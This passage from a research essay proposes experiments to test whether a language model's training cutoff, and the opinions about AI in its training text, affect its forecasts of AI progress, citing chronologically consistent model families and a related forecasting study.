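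The second test requires models that differ only in the cutoff date of their training text. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 wouldn't work, because the newer model is also more capable. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a suitable family, in which each model learned only from text available before a fixed date. The paper describes the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound, so these models may be too weak to make good use of a long summary. Researchers would also need to keep model size and the amount of training text constant, and include questions about slower-moving fields, because if later text raised forecasts on every subject equally, opinions about AI would not be the cause.

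*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on forecasting models trained on numbers, comparing versions frozen at an old cutoff with versions kept up to date. With a cutoff of 2000, the frozen and updated versions differed detectably in performance after the cutoff for the two smaller models (p = 0.028 and 0.024) but not for a larger one (p = 0.80). Because these models are trained on past figures and no commentary, a version trained on benchmark scores would show how much error comes from old data alone.

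Researchers could also test the effect of opinions alone by training some copies of a model further on sceptical essays about AI and others on enthusiastic ones, none containing new information, and then comparing the copies' forecasts. Unlike trials of human training, these experiments could show an effect within days, because researchers can see whether the forecasts differ before the outcomes are known. They would need the outcomes only to judge which forecasts are more accurate.
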